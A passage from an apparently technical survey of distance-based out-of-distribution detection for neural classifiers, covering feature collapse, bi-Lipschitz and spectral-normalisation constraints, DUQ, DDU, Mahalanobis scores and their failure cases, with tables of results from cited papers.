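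Suppose the vector before rescaling is αu + a. After rescaling to length 1, it approaches u/‖u‖ as α grows, so the score approaches a fixed value. For u = (3, 1), the limit is (0.95, 0.32), which is 0.32 from a centroid at (1, 0). With σ = 0.5, the kernel value approaches 0.81. For u = (−1, 0), it approaches 0.0003. A head on bounded features can therefore still give an unfamiliar input a very low score, but only if the input's features point in an unfamiliar direction.

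### Feature collapse

A toy problem from van Amersfoort and colleagues shows why training may leave nothing for the head to detect. Each input has two entries, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped by noise. The best possible classifier uses only x₁, so the feature extractor can drop x₂ without losing accuracy.

The classifier now receives the input (1, 1000). The second entry is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean, but an extractor that has dropped x₂ gives this input the same feature vector as (1, 0), an ordinary member of the positive class. The result about rays still holds, since multiplying (1, 1000) by a large α also makes x₁ large, but it doesn't help with (1, 1000) itself.

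Whether the classifier has made a mistake depends on what x₂ stands for. If both entries are medical measurements, a doctor would want to know about such an abnormal value. If x₂ is the surface temperature of a distant planet, ignoring it is correct. The training data are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether x₂ should be ignored.

A distance loss can make the problem worse. Suppose DUQ's two transformed features in this example are a function of x₁ and a scaled copy of x₂, s·x₂. Because x₂ is unrelated to the label, the centroid's second entry is 0, and the copy adds s²/2 to the average mean squared deviation. With DUQ's usual length scale of 0.1, this adds 25s² to the average loss for the correct class. Keeping x₂ at full size (s = 1) would add 25, so training shrinks s towards zero. A linear head with a softmax can give x₂ a weight of zero and leave the feature in place.

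van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, made this kind of collapse visible. They trained a network to separate two clusters in a plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The unconstrained feature extractor squashed the whole plane onto a single line, and a marked point that had been far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. A second extractor, constrained by a method explained below, kept the points roughly in their original arrangement.

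### The bi-Lipschitz condition

One way to rule out collapse is to tie distances between feature vectors to distances between inputs. A feature extractor is a bi-Lipschitz map if there are two positive constants κ₁ and κ₂ such that

κ₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖z − z′‖ ≤ κ₂‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′ with feature vectors z and z′. The lower limit makes the features sensitive, since two different inputs can never share a feature vector. The upper limit makes them smooth, so that a small change to an image cannot move z very far. An extractor that drops x₂ violates the lower limit for any positive κ₁.

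The lower limit also guarantees a minimum distance between z and a centroid c. If x is at distance D from a training input whose feature vector lies within r of c, then z is at least κ₁D − r from c. With κ₁ = 0.1, D = 50 and r = 2, that minimum is 3.

Classification works against distance preservation, because members of a class should end up close together even if their pixels differ a lot. Suppose two images of the same class are 20 apart and two images of different classes are 5 apart. The first pair must stay at least 20κ₁ apart, and the second can move to at most 5κ₂ apart. The second pair can end up farther apart than the first only if κ₂ is more than four times κ₁. The condition therefore still allows classification, but the two constants cannot be close to each other.

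For most image classifiers, no positive κ₁ can hold for every pair of inputs. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the Wide ResNet networks in several of these experiments produce 640 features. By a theorem in topology, no continuous map from a space of 3,072 dimensions to one of 640 can be one-to-one. Within each region, a ReLU extractor multiplies the image by a matrix with 640 rows and 3,072 columns. Any such matrix maps at least 2,432 independent directions to zero, so small changes in those directions have no effect on z.

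At best, then, the lower limit can hold among the images that matter, which probably fill only a small part of pixel space. Even for those images, pixel distance is a questionable standard, because the limit keeps the feature vectors of a photograph and a slightly shifted copy apart, although a good classifier should treat them alike. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this tension between sensitivity and accuracy and recommend building known invariances into the network, as convolutions do for shifts.

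A reversible network never reduces the number of dimensions, so the input can always be recovered from the features. DUQ gave good results with such an extractor on the two crescent-shaped classes. On images, however, it needed a lot of memory, and the researchers could not get good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates.

### DUQ's gradient penalty

DUQ encourages sensitivity with an extra term in its loss. Write S for the sum of the kernel values of all classes and ∇S for its gradient with respect to the input. For each training example, the gradient penalty is

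λ(‖∇S‖² − 1)²

where λ sets its weight. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1, and it rises when the gradient is longer or shorter. If no small change to an input affects S, the gradient is zero and the penalty is λ, so training has a reason to avoid complete collapse around its examples. A one-sided version, λ max(0, ‖∇S‖² − 1), punishes only gradients that are too long, and a constant function satisfies it perfectly. With the one-sided penalty, or with none, DUQ stayed certain in large areas outside the two crescents. With the two-sided penalty, it was certain only on the crescents themselves.

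The penalty is still much weaker than the bi-Lipschitz condition. S is a single number, so its gradient is a single direction in pixel space, and the penalty does not constrain the extractor in perpendicular directions. In the toy problem, an extractor could drop x₂ and incur no penalty, as long as S changed with x₁ at the right rate. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative for this reason. They also tried penalising the gradients of the features, or of each kernel value separately, which seems closer to the aim. These gradients take a lot of compute to calculate exactly, and the random estimates they used instead were too noisy on larger datasets.

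The clearest evidence for the penalty comes from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 94.1% | 0.906 |
| DUQ without penalty | 94.2% | 0.861 |
| DUQ with λ = 0.5 | 93.2% | 0.927 |

Without the penalty, the distance-based head was worse at detecting SVHN than an ordinary softmax. The researchers suspect that photographs vary so much within each class that training strongly favors collapsing them onto the centroids. The penalty raised the AUROC by 0.066 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The researchers chose its weight without OOD images, by checking how well the kernel values separated correct from incorrect predictions on held-out CIFAR-10 images.

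The results on FashionMNIST are more mixed. The table shows how the weight affected accuracy on clothing and AUROC on two OOD sets, one of pictures of letters and one of MNIST digits.

| Weight λ | Accuracy | AUROC, letters | AUROC, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

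With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, which helped a lot on CIFAR-10, detection of digits was worse than with no penalty. Detection of letters improved at every weight, but in most cases by less than the variation between training runs. So the best weight depends on the training data, and a weight that improves detection of one kind of OOD input can worsen detection of another.

### Spectral normalisation and residual blocks

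A second method builds the constraint into the network's layers. Most modern image networks consist of residual blocks, each of which computes a change g(h) to its input h and adds it to the input:

h → h + g(h)

Suppose that g stretches distances by at most a factor c, where c is less than 1. For two inputs h and h′, the unchanged copies are ‖h − h′‖ apart, and the added changes differ by at most c‖h − h′‖. The outputs are therefore at least (1 − c)‖h − h′‖ and at most (1 + c)‖h − h′‖ apart. After L blocks, the limits are

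(1 − c)^L and (1 + c)^L

times the original distance. Spectral normalisation is a way to keep c small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and the method scales the matrix down whenever this norm exceeds a chosen coefficient. ReLUs never increase distances, so the product of the norms limits how far g can stretch them.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5 and ten blocks, the lower and upper factors are about 0.001 and 58. Two images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 can be at most 55.4 apart, so the lower limit on the distance between their feature vectors is at most about 0.05. With c = 0.1, the factors are 0.35 and 2.6, but each block can then make only small changes to its input, which limits what the network can learn.

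In practice, the coefficient c is often too large for the lower limit to guarantee anything, because the factor 1 − c is negative for any c above 1. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried coefficients from 1 to 15 and chose 6 and 7, which gave the lowest loss on held-out data.

Batch normalisation can also defeat the constraint, because it divides each channel by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned number, which can stretch distances. In the 2021 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues measured stretching factors of up to about 12 in trained ResNets, and 95% of the factors for individual channels were above 1. If the convolutions in g together have a factor of 0.5 and a batch normalisation layer has a factor of 12, the limit for g is 6. The researchers therefore extended spectral normalisation to batch normalisation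 layers. But they still had to estimate the norm for convolutions larger than one pixel, and the estimate can be too low.

These limits describe the worst case, in which every block cancels as much of its input as possible. An actual network may preserve distances much better, because each residual connection passes on a full copy of its input. SNGP and DUE, the 2021 paper's method, rely on the same combination of residual connections and spectral normalisation, but place a Gaussian process on the features instead of one centroid per class.

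It is hard to tell how much the architecture and spectral normalisation each contribute. With one Gaussian-process head, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.498 on a VGG-19, which has no residual connections, and 0.959 on a Wide ResNet with spectral normalisation, but this comparison changes both factors at once. With another Gaussian-process head, the VGG-19 reached 0.876, so an extractor without spectral normalisation does not always fail completely.

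### Deep deterministic uncertainty

If the feature extractor preserves enough, a simple head may be sufficient. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this idea with deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which leaves the linear head and its loss unchanged:

1. Train a softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation.
2. Pass the training data through it once, and fit a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class, with a separate covariance for every class.
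3. For a new input, add up the densities of all the Gaussians at z, weighted by class frequency. A low total means high epistemic uncertainty.
4. If the density is high, use the entropy of the softmax probabilities to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

An input with low density is unlike the training data, so its softmax probabilities are unreliable. If density and entropy are both high, the input is ambiguous in a way the training data covers, such as a digit that could be a 3 or an 8.

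DDU needs both outputs because the best model of the density is generally not the best model of the class probabilities. Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in which 4% of the labels are wrong. The Gaussian mixture that best fits the points and labels together shows no aleatoric uncertainty at a point with a noisy label, even though the label is uncertain.

Unlike the full method of Lee and colleagues, DDU does not alter the input, combine layers or tune anything on OOD images. The table gives results for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs.

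| Method | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Five networks, entropy of the average | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

A single network with DDU detected OOD inputs about as well as five networks, and it was as accurate as an ordinary softmax network. Its improvement over DUQ suggests that good detection on these datasets does not require the radial basis head and its special loss. But the table compares complete methods, so it does not show how much of DDU's lead comes from the normalisation and how much from the Gaussians. Mukhoti and colleagues note that residual connections alone make a network sensitive to its input.

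Their tests with other architectures suggest that the extractor matters. They trained three networks on clear and ambiguous digits and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. The densities of the digits and the clothing overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, which have no residual connections, but not in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation.

Detection was much harder on ImageNet, where the OOD set was ImageNet-O, photographs selected to be difficult for ImageNet classifiers. Softmax entropy was no better than guessing. DDU reached an AUROC of 0.594 with a ResNet-50 and 0.632 with a wider ResNet, compared with 0.555 and 0.580 for three-network ensembles. With a VGG-16, DDU reached only 0.517 and the ensemble 0.566. The ranking agrees with the smaller experiments, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.63 would miss many OOD images or raise many false alarms.

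### More regularisation and detection

Postels and colleagues found that the strength of the distance-preserving constraint had no clear effect on OOD detection for DUQ, DDU or SNGP. They trained all three on MNIST with a range of regularisation strengths, and measured the AUROC on FashionMNIST and on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. They then repeated the experiment with most of these methods, using FashionMNIST for training and MNIST and Omniglot as OOD sets. If these methods work because they preserve distances, a stronger constraint should improve detection, at least until it begins to harm accuracy.

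They also rotated the MNIST test digits by up to 180 degrees and checked whether wrong predictions got higher uncertainty scores than correct ones. For DUQ, the quality of this ranking correlated at −0.83 with the strength of the gradient penalty, so a stronger penalty tended to make the ranking worse. This correlation is for detecting errors on rotated digits, not for OOD detection.

The experiment's feature extractor was a small network with three hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, and its description mentions no residual connections. Without them, spectral normalisation limits how much distances stretch but not how much they shrink. The null result for DDU and SNGP is therefore weak evidence about residual networks. The result for DUQ is stronger evidence, because its gradient penalty does not depend on the architecture.

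A fourth method, MIR, which Postels and other colleagues had proposed earlier, adds a second network during training to reconstruct the input from the features. Strengthening this regularisation did improve both OOD detection and the ranking of errors. In the toy problem, the reconstruction would be poor without x₂, so training would encourage the extractor to retain it.

Postels and colleagues also compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with residual networks. Another method, DCU, first uses contrastive learning to train the extractor to recognise differently altered copies of the same image.

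| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 86.0% | 0.843 | 0.766 |
| DDU | 88.4% | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| MIR | 88.9% | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| DCU | 94.5% | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| Ensemble | 91.0% | 0.937 | 0.758 |

DUQ and DDU had the lowest AUROCs on SVHN, but SNGP, which also constrains distances, did slightly better than MIR, so the kind of regularisation alone does not explain the ranking. DCU's lead does not isolate the effect of contrastive learning, because DCU also trained for longer and used much more data augmentation. Choosing the regularisation by held-out loss gave DUQ a penalty weight of zero, and its AUROC of 0.843 is close to the 0.861 that van Amersfoort and colleagues found without the penalty. Held-out loss measures classification, so selecting by it does not favour sensitivity that only OOD detection needs.

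DDU's AUROC of 0.663 on SVHN is far below the 0.979 that Mukhoti and colleagues reported. The two groups used different networks and training settings, and the accuracies of 88.4% and 96.0% show that the extractors differed in quality. The comparison shows that DDU's good results depend on more than adding spectral normalisation and fitting Gaussians, though it does not prove that distance constraints are useless.

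Postels and colleagues suggest that the constraints fail to track detection performance because pixel distance means little for images. The type of head may be another reason. If an extractor keeps x₂ but shrinks it to a thousandth of its size, the input (1, 1000) differs from (1, 0) by only 1 in feature space, so a kernel with a fixed length scale may treat it as familiar. A Mahalanobis score divides by the spread of the training features, which is now 0.001 in that direction, and still places the input 1,000 standard deviations from the mean. Heads fitted after training, including DDU's Gaussians, can therefore tolerate strong shrinking as long as the features keep every relevant direction. But if the extractor passes x₂ through a tanh, which levels off at 1, the input is only about 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, and rescaling cannot recover the difference.

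Familiar features also do not guarantee a correct prediction. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, DDU's density separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.782 for softmax entropy and 0.850 for an ensemble. In a simulated driving task, networks trained on midday scenes labelled every pixel of scenes with changing daylight and rain. DDU's AUROC for finding wrong pixels was 0.467, slightly worse than guessing, while softmax entropy reached 0.854. Postels and colleagues therefore advise against relying only on feature distances or densities to predict errors.

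### Pulling each class together

Centre loss does the opposite of a lower limit on distances. It adds a term to the training loss that pulls each feature vector towards its class mean, much as convolutional prototype learning pulls features towards prototypes. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss. In the detector, a small network trained on CIFAR-10 images, noise and 5,000 SVHN images combined a Mahalanobis score on unit-length features with two other signals.

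The centre loss term tripled a measure of how compact the classes were relative to the gaps between them, from 2.5 to 7.5, and accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.4%. The average AUROC for OOD detection on SVHN, part of CIFAR-100 and random noise fell from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray concludes that tight clusters significantly harm OOD detection.

The evidence for this is thin because each figure comes from a single training run. When Ray repeated the version with centre loss five times, its average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The version without centre loss was not repeated, so the difference of 0.012 could be largely due to chance. The direction agrees with DUQ's results on CIFAR-10, where a loss that gathers each class around a centroid did worse than a softmax until the gradient penalty was added. However, if centre loss only shrank the clusters evenly, a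 Mahalanobis score could compensate by rescaling, so any real harm would have to come from information that the extractor discards.

Work on Lipschitz training in 2026 has concentrated on the upper limit. For example, an extractor that maps every image to the same point would satisfy the penalty of Khan and colleagues. Preventing this collapse would require a second penalty for feature vectors that are too close together. The small random noise that Khan and colleagues use to create neighbours would be a poor test for collapse, because in a ReLU network with 3,072 inputs and 640 features, at least 79% of the noise's squared length lies, on average, in directions that don't affect the features.

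## Where distance scores fail on real data

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

A network trained to tell cats from airplanes and trucks does not need to learn what separates a cat from a dog. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on these three CIFAR-10 classes and used dog pictures as OOD inputs. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

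Li and colleagues argue that no change to the formula can fix this, because a feature-based score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, not whether the input comes from another source. To find out how much this affects larger networks, they examined why the Mahalanobis score falls short of a perfect AUROC on two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet.

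Part of the shortfall arises because the features of some OOD images are indistinguishable from those of familiar images. Li and colleagues estimate this part with an oracle, a linear classifier trained on feature vectors labeled as familiar or OOD. Even with these labels, which no real detector has, the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on the harder OOD sets. Li and colleagues count the remaining error as irreducible.

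This estimate may be somewhat too high, because a distance score can outperform a linear classifier. For example, if a single feature has a mean of 0 in both groups, with a spread of 1 for familiar inputs and 3 for OOD inputs, no linear classifier can exceed an AUROC of 0.5, but the distance from the mean reaches about 0.80.

Distance scores also fail partly because of irrelevant features, the directions in which familiar and OOD inputs do not differ. Suppose OOD inputs are shifted by two standard deviations in each of ten directions, which adds 40 on average to their squared Mahalanobis distance. Using only those ten directions gives an AUROC above 0.99. Adding 500 directions with no shift lowers it to about 0.80, because their random variation obscures the difference.

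To measure this effect, Li and colleagues computed the principal components of familiar and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, it nearly closed the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle, so the transformers' features contained most of the information that a linear classifier could use.

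The right directions are hard to find without OOD images. In the smaller transformer, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set of objects outside the ImageNet classes, improved detection of that set but made detection of textures and nature photographs considerably worse.

Restricting the Mahalanobis score to directions chosen from the training data alone can still improve it. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* tested a filter that keeps only the principal components accounting for a fixed share of the training features' variance. On convolutional networks, the filter improved the score in 50 of 64 paired comparisons, but not enough to place it among the best detectors.

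Richer features help more when the unfamiliar inputs show a completely different subject. In experiments by Pearce and colleagues, the loss attributed to overlapping features ranged from 0.5 points for a network trained on MNIST to 17.5 points for one trained on CIFAR-100. They then fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet separately on five collections, including satellite images, pets and flowers, each time using the other four as OOD sets. The density score's average AUROC rounded to 1.000. Pets and satellite images look very different, however, so this result is weak evidence that the score can separate similar subjects such as cats and dogs. According to Li and colleagues, larger models and more data are among the remedies that do not fix the basic mismatch.

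### Signals in directions with little variance

Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the directions in which familiar inputs hardly vary can carry most of the OOD signal. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) study when a distance score loses that signal, using networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. The features that distinguish a tissue slide from a street scene are the same in every training image, so they don't help predict the label, and training puts little pressure on the network to preserve them. Most of the variance ends up in the class subspace, the few directions along which the class means differ.

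Their theorem concerns the distance from an input's feature vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training features. It has three main conditions:

- The feature vectors of familiar inputs extend very little outside the main subspace. Their average squared length there is at most τ².
- The difference between familiar and OOD inputs lies mostly in directions whose variance is a small fraction of the largest variance.
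- Within the main subspace, the two groups differ by no more than a small amount ε.

The distance scores of the two groups then have nearly the same distribution. Moving one group's scores by at most ε + 4τ² on average would make the two distributions match. If ε and τ are both small, no threshold on the distance can separate the groups well.

The proof shows that dropping the directions outside the subspace hardly changes the distance between two feature vectors if both have small components in those directions. The OOD input must also meet this condition, although it is stated only for in-distribution inputs. Yang and colleagues describe their bounds as a diagnostic tool, not as sharp guarantees.

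The theorem uses ordinary distances, but the Mahalanobis score divides by the variance, which enlarges small deviations. Yang and colleagues give a separate argument for this score, based on shrinkage. The form they analyse adds a constant λ to the variance in every direction, which limits how much the score can enlarge a deviation.

Suppose a class has a variance of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. An unfamiliar input is typical of the class in the first direction but lies 1 unit from the class mean in the second, which is ten standard deviations.

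| Score | Familiar input, on average | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | 100.01 | 101 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 101 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance, λ = 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance, λ = 0.001 | 1.9 | 92 |

The Euclidean distance almost misses the deviation, and the Mahalanobis distance with λ = 1 does little better. With λ = 0.001, the deviation is still obvious. The argument for the Mahalanobis score therefore depends on OOD deviations being small compared with both λ and the largest variance.

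Yang and colleagues' own measurements suggest that some signal usually remains. They trained ResNet-50 networks on eight single-domain datasets, with five class splits for each. In 38 of the 40 cases, the component of the feature vector outside the class subspace was longer for OOD inputs than for familiar ones.

They also measured how many directions the features effectively used, weighting each direction by its share of the variance. On six datasets, this number was close to the number of classes. On the other two, photographs of rocks and of household waste, it was about 62 and 13 times the number of classes, probably because images within each class differ so much. Broad pretraining did not prevent the problem. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on a single domain, the effective number of directions fell during training while the miss rate tended to rise.

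Their remedy, teacher-guided training, uses DINOv2 as a fixed source of more varied features:

1. Compute DINOv2's features for each training image, and remove the directions that separate the classes.
2. Train the classifier with its usual loss, and train a second head on the same feature extractor to predict what remains of DINOv2's features.
3. After training, discard DINOv2 and the second head.

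The second head encourages the extractor to keep information that the labels do not require, much as reconstructing the input does in MIR. On OOD inputs from other domains, a ResNet-50's average miss rate fell by 11.6 percentage points with the Mahalanobis score and 12.9 with the nearest-neighbour distance. Classification accuracy stayed about the same, and predictions took no longer.

DINOv2 features cannot simply replace the classifier's own. Used alone, they missed 1.1% of inputs from other domains but 81.2% of inputs from unseen classes within the same domain. For a tissue classifier, detecting a new type of tissue requires different features from detecting a photograph of a street.

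### Shorter feature vectors

A distance score works only if unfamiliar inputs are farther from the class means than familiar ones. In many networks, however, unfamiliar inputs produce shorter feature vectors, which can place them between the classes.

Kang and colleagues traced this effect through a small network trained on MNIST and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, using increasingly rotated or noisy images. In the later layers, the product of the weight matrix and its input became smaller as the images became less familiar, and the reduction grew from layer to layer. Each weight matrix responds mainly to a limited set of directions. The features of altered images lie further outside that set than those of familiar images, so less of them reaches the next layer.

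Pearce and colleagues explain the effect in terms of convolutional filters, which respond most strongly to the patterns they have learned. An unfamiliar image usually lacks these patterns or combines them in unusual ways. In their ResNet-18 networks, the feature vectors of OOD images tended to be shorter and less closely aligned with any class's weight vector.

Short feature vectors lower a softmax classifier's confidence, but under a distance head they can have the opposite effect, as a calculation shows that comes from neither paper. Suppose that a network has 512 independent features with a spread of 1 within each class, that the overall mean is at the origin, and that each class mean is at distance m from it. If the feature vector of a typical class member shrinks to a fraction t of its length, its average squared distance from the class mean becomes

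(1 − t)² m² + 512 t²

| Remaining length t | m = 10 | m = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 512 | 512 |
| 75% | 294 | 344 |
| 50% | 153 | 353 |
| 25% | 88 | 538 |
| 0% | 100 | 900 |

Small deviations in hundreds of directions add up, so an ordinary class member is far from its own mean. Shortening the vector reduces them all. With m = 10, this reduction outweighs the movement away from the class mean at every length in the table, and even a vector of zeros scores as much more familiar than a typical training example. With m = 30, a vector must lose nearly three quarters of its length before it scores as less familiar than an ordinary class member. The effect therefore matters most when the class means are close together relative to the variation within each class.

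Kang and colleagues showed that feature vectors become shorter, but they did not test whether this harms distance scores. The most direct evidence of harm comes from Müller and Hein's test with artificially shortened feature vectors. Their method of rescaling the vectors to unit length removes this particular error.

In the example, a detector could also flag distances that are unusually small. If the features are Gaussian, the squared distances of familiar inputs have an average of 512 and a standard deviation of 32, so a value of 153 is about 11 standard deviations below average. In practice, feature lengths vary more than they would under a Gaussian, which would make this test less sensitive.

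### Shifts that reverse the score

Some changes to the input make the Mahalanobis score worse than guessing. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested detectors on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They trained one network to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones in the TUAB dataset, and another to recognise dementia and mild cognitive impairment in the CAUEEG dataset. They then altered the test recordings to mimic plausible equipment or processing errors, such as a wrong sampling rate or swapped channels.

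The table gives AUROCs for one strong version of each change. SITN is a score from a separate generative model trained on the same recordings without labels. The model converts a recording into noise, and SITN tests whether the result looks like the Gaussian noise the model started from in training. Bomatter and Gouk developed SITN with a colleague.

| Change to the recording | TUAB, Mahalanobis | CAUEEG, Mahalanobis | TUAB, softmax | TUAB, SITN |
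|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled from 100 to 200 Hz | 0.654 | 0.640 | 0.383 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.775 | 0.799 | 0.526 | 0.942 |
| Different reference electrodes (bipolar) | 0.786 | 0.861 | 0.752 | 0.996 |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz reduced | 0.285 | 0.153 | 0.446 | 0.872 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz reduced | 0.541 | 0.519 | 0.511 | 0.990 |

The Mahalanobis score was better than softmax confidence on the first three changes, but the high-pass filter, which reduces low frequencies, reversed its ranking. An AUROC of 0.153 means that the filtered recording scored as more familiar than the original in about 85% of random pairs. Even a mild filter, with a cutoff of 2 Hz instead of the 1 Hz used for the training data, caused a reversal, with AUROCs of 0.348 and 0.263.

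Bomatter and Gouk do not explain the reversal. It may occur because EEG signals are strongest at low frequencies, so the high-pass filter leaves a weaker signal and probably shorter feature vectors. The generative model's raw likelihood was also misleading. It was highest for completely flat recordings, and its AUROC on TUAB was also below 0.5 under the high-pass filter. But its AUROC was even lower under the low-pass filter, where the Mahalanobis score stayed near 0.5, so a weaker or simpler signal cannot be the whole explanation.

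A two-sided score, which flags unusually low values as well as unusually high ones, is a better candidate than a reversed Mahalanobis score, which would fail on the other changes. Bomatter and Gouk tested a two-sided score based on the likelihood on TUAB. It raised the AUROC from 0.016 to 0.975 under the strongest low-pass filter, but only from 0.367 to 0.546 under the strongest high-pass filter, probably because most of the high-pass filtered recordings still had likelihoods within the familiar range. They did not test a two-sided Mahalanobis score.

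The low-pass results also support Li and colleagues' argument. SITN's AUROC of 0.990 shows that the recordings contained clear evidence of the change. The Mahalanobis score reached only 0.541 on the classifier's features, so the network had either discarded the evidence or kept it in a form that this score could not detect.

### Familiar inputs that the network gets wrong

A detector in everyday use should also catch mistakes on ordinary inputs. Distance is a weak guide to these mistakes because it ignores which side of the centroid a feature vector is on. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with class centroids at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), the points (0, 0) and (4, 0) are both at distance 2 from the right-hand centroid. But (0, 0) is on the boundary between the classes, where half of all predictions are wrong, while (4, 0) is well inside the right-hand region, where the linear head's confidence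 is practically 100%.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) compared distance scores with softmax scores on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images, and the AUROC measures how well a score separates these mistakes from correct predictions. Two combined scores used a logistic regression fitted to 1,000 images, 76 of which the network had misclassified.

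| Score | AUROC for mistakes |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.923 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.923 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 0.881 |
| Distance alone | 0.822 |

Adding distance made the combined score worse, although the regression could have given it a weight of zero. Gogulapati suggests that part of the reason may be that the regression fits the probability of a mistake rather than the order of the scores. The small number of mistakes may also have led to poor weights.

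Gogulapati also chose thresholds with a statistical guarantee that the error rate among accepted images would stay below 5%. With 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold, a threshold on entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images and one on the three-part score accepted 80.6%. With only 250 labelled images, no threshold on distance or on the three-part score could meet the guarantee.

These results do not show how well a full Mahalanobis score would perform. Gogulapati used a diagonal distance, which ignores correlations between features, and divided each feature by its spread across all classes combined, which gave less weight to features that separate the classes well. The experiment covered one training run on one dataset and included no OOD inputs.

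Broader tests gave similar results. Postels and colleagues found that softmax entropy separated correct from incorrect predictions better than DDU's feature density did. *A Systematic Analysis* ranked 22 scores, including the full Mahalanobis distance. Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at finding mistakes on familiar images for both convolutional networks and transformers.

A detector can therefore use one score for unfamiliar inputs and another for difficult ones. Bomatter and Gouk tried this on an equal mix of original TUAB recordings and copies resampled to 200 Hz.

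| Reason for rejection | Share accepted | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 67.5% |
| Low softmax confidence | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| High SITN score | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Either | 43.7% | 84.1% |

SITN removed nearly all the resampled recordings, and softmax confidence then removed difficult cases among the originals. A Mahalanobis score would probably have been a poor substitute for SITN, since its AUROC on the same change was 0.654.

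Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, found that deliberately altered inputs can defeat Mahalanobis scores as well as softmax confidence.

### How distance scores rank against the alternatives

In the same comparison of 22 scores, the best detector changes with the network and the type of OOD input. The comparison covers a VGG-13 convolutional network, trained from scratch in three ways, and a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on the familiar classes. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. A clustering algorithm sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far, using distances between the datasets computed with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. House numbers from SVHN, for example, are mid for the CIFAR networks but far for those trained on TinyImageNet.

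The comparison treats scores as joint winners if a statistical test cannot separate them from the best one. Several of the winners use distance or direction in feature space, but not in the same way as the Mahalanobis score:

- CTM uses the angle between an input's feature vector and the class means.
- fDBD measures how far the feature vector is from the boundaries between classes.
- NNGuide combines the logits with the input's similarity to its nearest training examples.
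- Residual scores measure the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data. Reconstruction errors are closely related, and the kernel version first applies a non-linear transformation.

The energy score, which also appears among the winners, is a smooth version of the largest logit. The table lists the most frequent winners.

| Inputs to detect | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
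|---|---|---|
| Misclassified familiar images | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near OOD | Energy and largest logit, often NNGuide | No clear winner |
| Mid OOD | CTM, fDBD and energy | Kernel reconstruction error |
| Far OOD | CTM, fDBD and NNGuide | Residual, ViM and pNML |

The pNML score measures how easily refitting the last layer could make any label fit the input. For VGG-13, logits work best on near OOD inputs, and scores based on feature geometry become more competitive as inputs become less familiar. CTM's success shows that class means can help detect OOD inputs even without a covariance matrix.

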